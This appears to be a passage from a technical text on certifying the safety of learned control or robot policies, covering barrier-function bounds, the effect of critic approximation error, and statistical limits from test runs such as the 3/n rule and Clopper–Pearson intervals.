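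The function (G − U)/(G + δ) meets both requirements. In Example 6 it has η = 0.0901 and β = 0.00091, so the bound for 100 steps is 0.181 instead of 0.246. The bound reaches 1 only at T = 1,000, when the true probability is 63%.

The guaranteed safety probability depends heavily on the choice of barrier function. On their ten-step test system, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtained a guarantee of 0.8275 with a fourth-degree polynomial, but 0 with the simplest barrier function, which is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere.

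If β is 0, the bound is η for every T and therefore also limits the probability of eventual failure. The discounted safety equation doesn't ensure this, because it allows F to grow on average by a factor of 1/γ at each step. Xue (2024) derives necessary and sufficient barrier-like conditions for endless runs.

### Exact values and learned values

All the bounds from R, J, W and U require the exact solution. A learned approximation can be too high, which makes the bound look stronger than it is.

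If the engineer can prove that the critic's error is at most ε, subtracting ε from the learned value makes the bound valid again. But the corrected bound may be too weak to certify anything. The 1% requirement over 100 steps needed U to be at least 0.9927. With ε = 0.01, the learned value would have to be at least 1.0027, above the highest possible margin of 1. Solanki and colleagues' network had an average error twice as large as this ε.

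Another option is to check the learned function directly. The proof used only three facts about U: it is at most G everywhere, it is at most −δ in failure states, and in acceptable states it satisfies U(x) ≤ (1 − γ)G + γE[U(x′)]. Any function with these properties gives a valid bound, even if it doesn't solve the safety equation.

However, the properties must hold in every state, and testing a sample of states doesn't prove that they do. Laurenti and Lahijanian report that the work of proving a neural barrier function valid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Learning the failure probability itself doesn't avoid the problem. Huh and Yang guarantee safety during training only if there is no approximation error.

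### What test runs add

An engineer can also estimate the expected margin, the variance and the failure probability without a critic or a discount, by running the finished system many times and recording M for each run.

If n independent runs produce no failure, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5%, as for the 500 runs of Jones and colleagues, gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives limits of 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50.

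Some failures are acceptable if there are enough runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which is the highest failure probability that the observed number of failures doesn't rule out at the chosen confidence level. A policy passes only if this limit is no higher than the permitted failure probability. For a 95% limit of 0.1%, the test requires about 3,000 runs if none fail, about 4,740 if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. The engineer should fix the number of runs in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

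It often takes far more runs to determine the sign of E[M] than to show that a system usually fails. Mestres and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of a sample average when the values have a known range. In Example 2, M ranges from −1 to 10, so the inequality requires about 18,000 runs to ensure with 95% confidence that the sample average is no more than 0.1 above E[M]. But 18 failures in the first 20 runs would show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails more than 71% of the time.

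A sample average can also miss a rare but severe failure. In Example 3, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs contain no failure, and the sample average is then 1 instead of −1.01. The 3/n rule still gives a correct limit of about 3% in that case.

The limits apply only to runs of the tested length. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the same 3/n rule when a trial finds no side effects, and advises asking how many patients the trial followed and for how long. *Physical AI* adds that robot trials may not be independent if they share equipment or operators.

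Sampling alone can't certify the worst case. The lowest M in the test runs is only an upper bound on the worst-case margin. If one run in a million fails, 3,000 runs have a 99.7% chance of including no failures. After n runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that a new run has at most about a 3/n chance of going below the lowest recorded margin, but can't tell from the runs how far below it would go.

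To rule out failure altogether, the engineer needs more information about the system, such as a minimum probability for any possible failure. In the earlier five-state chain, any possible failure had a probability of at least 0.0001 within four steps. After about 30,000 four-step runs without a failure, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that no path from that start can ever fail.
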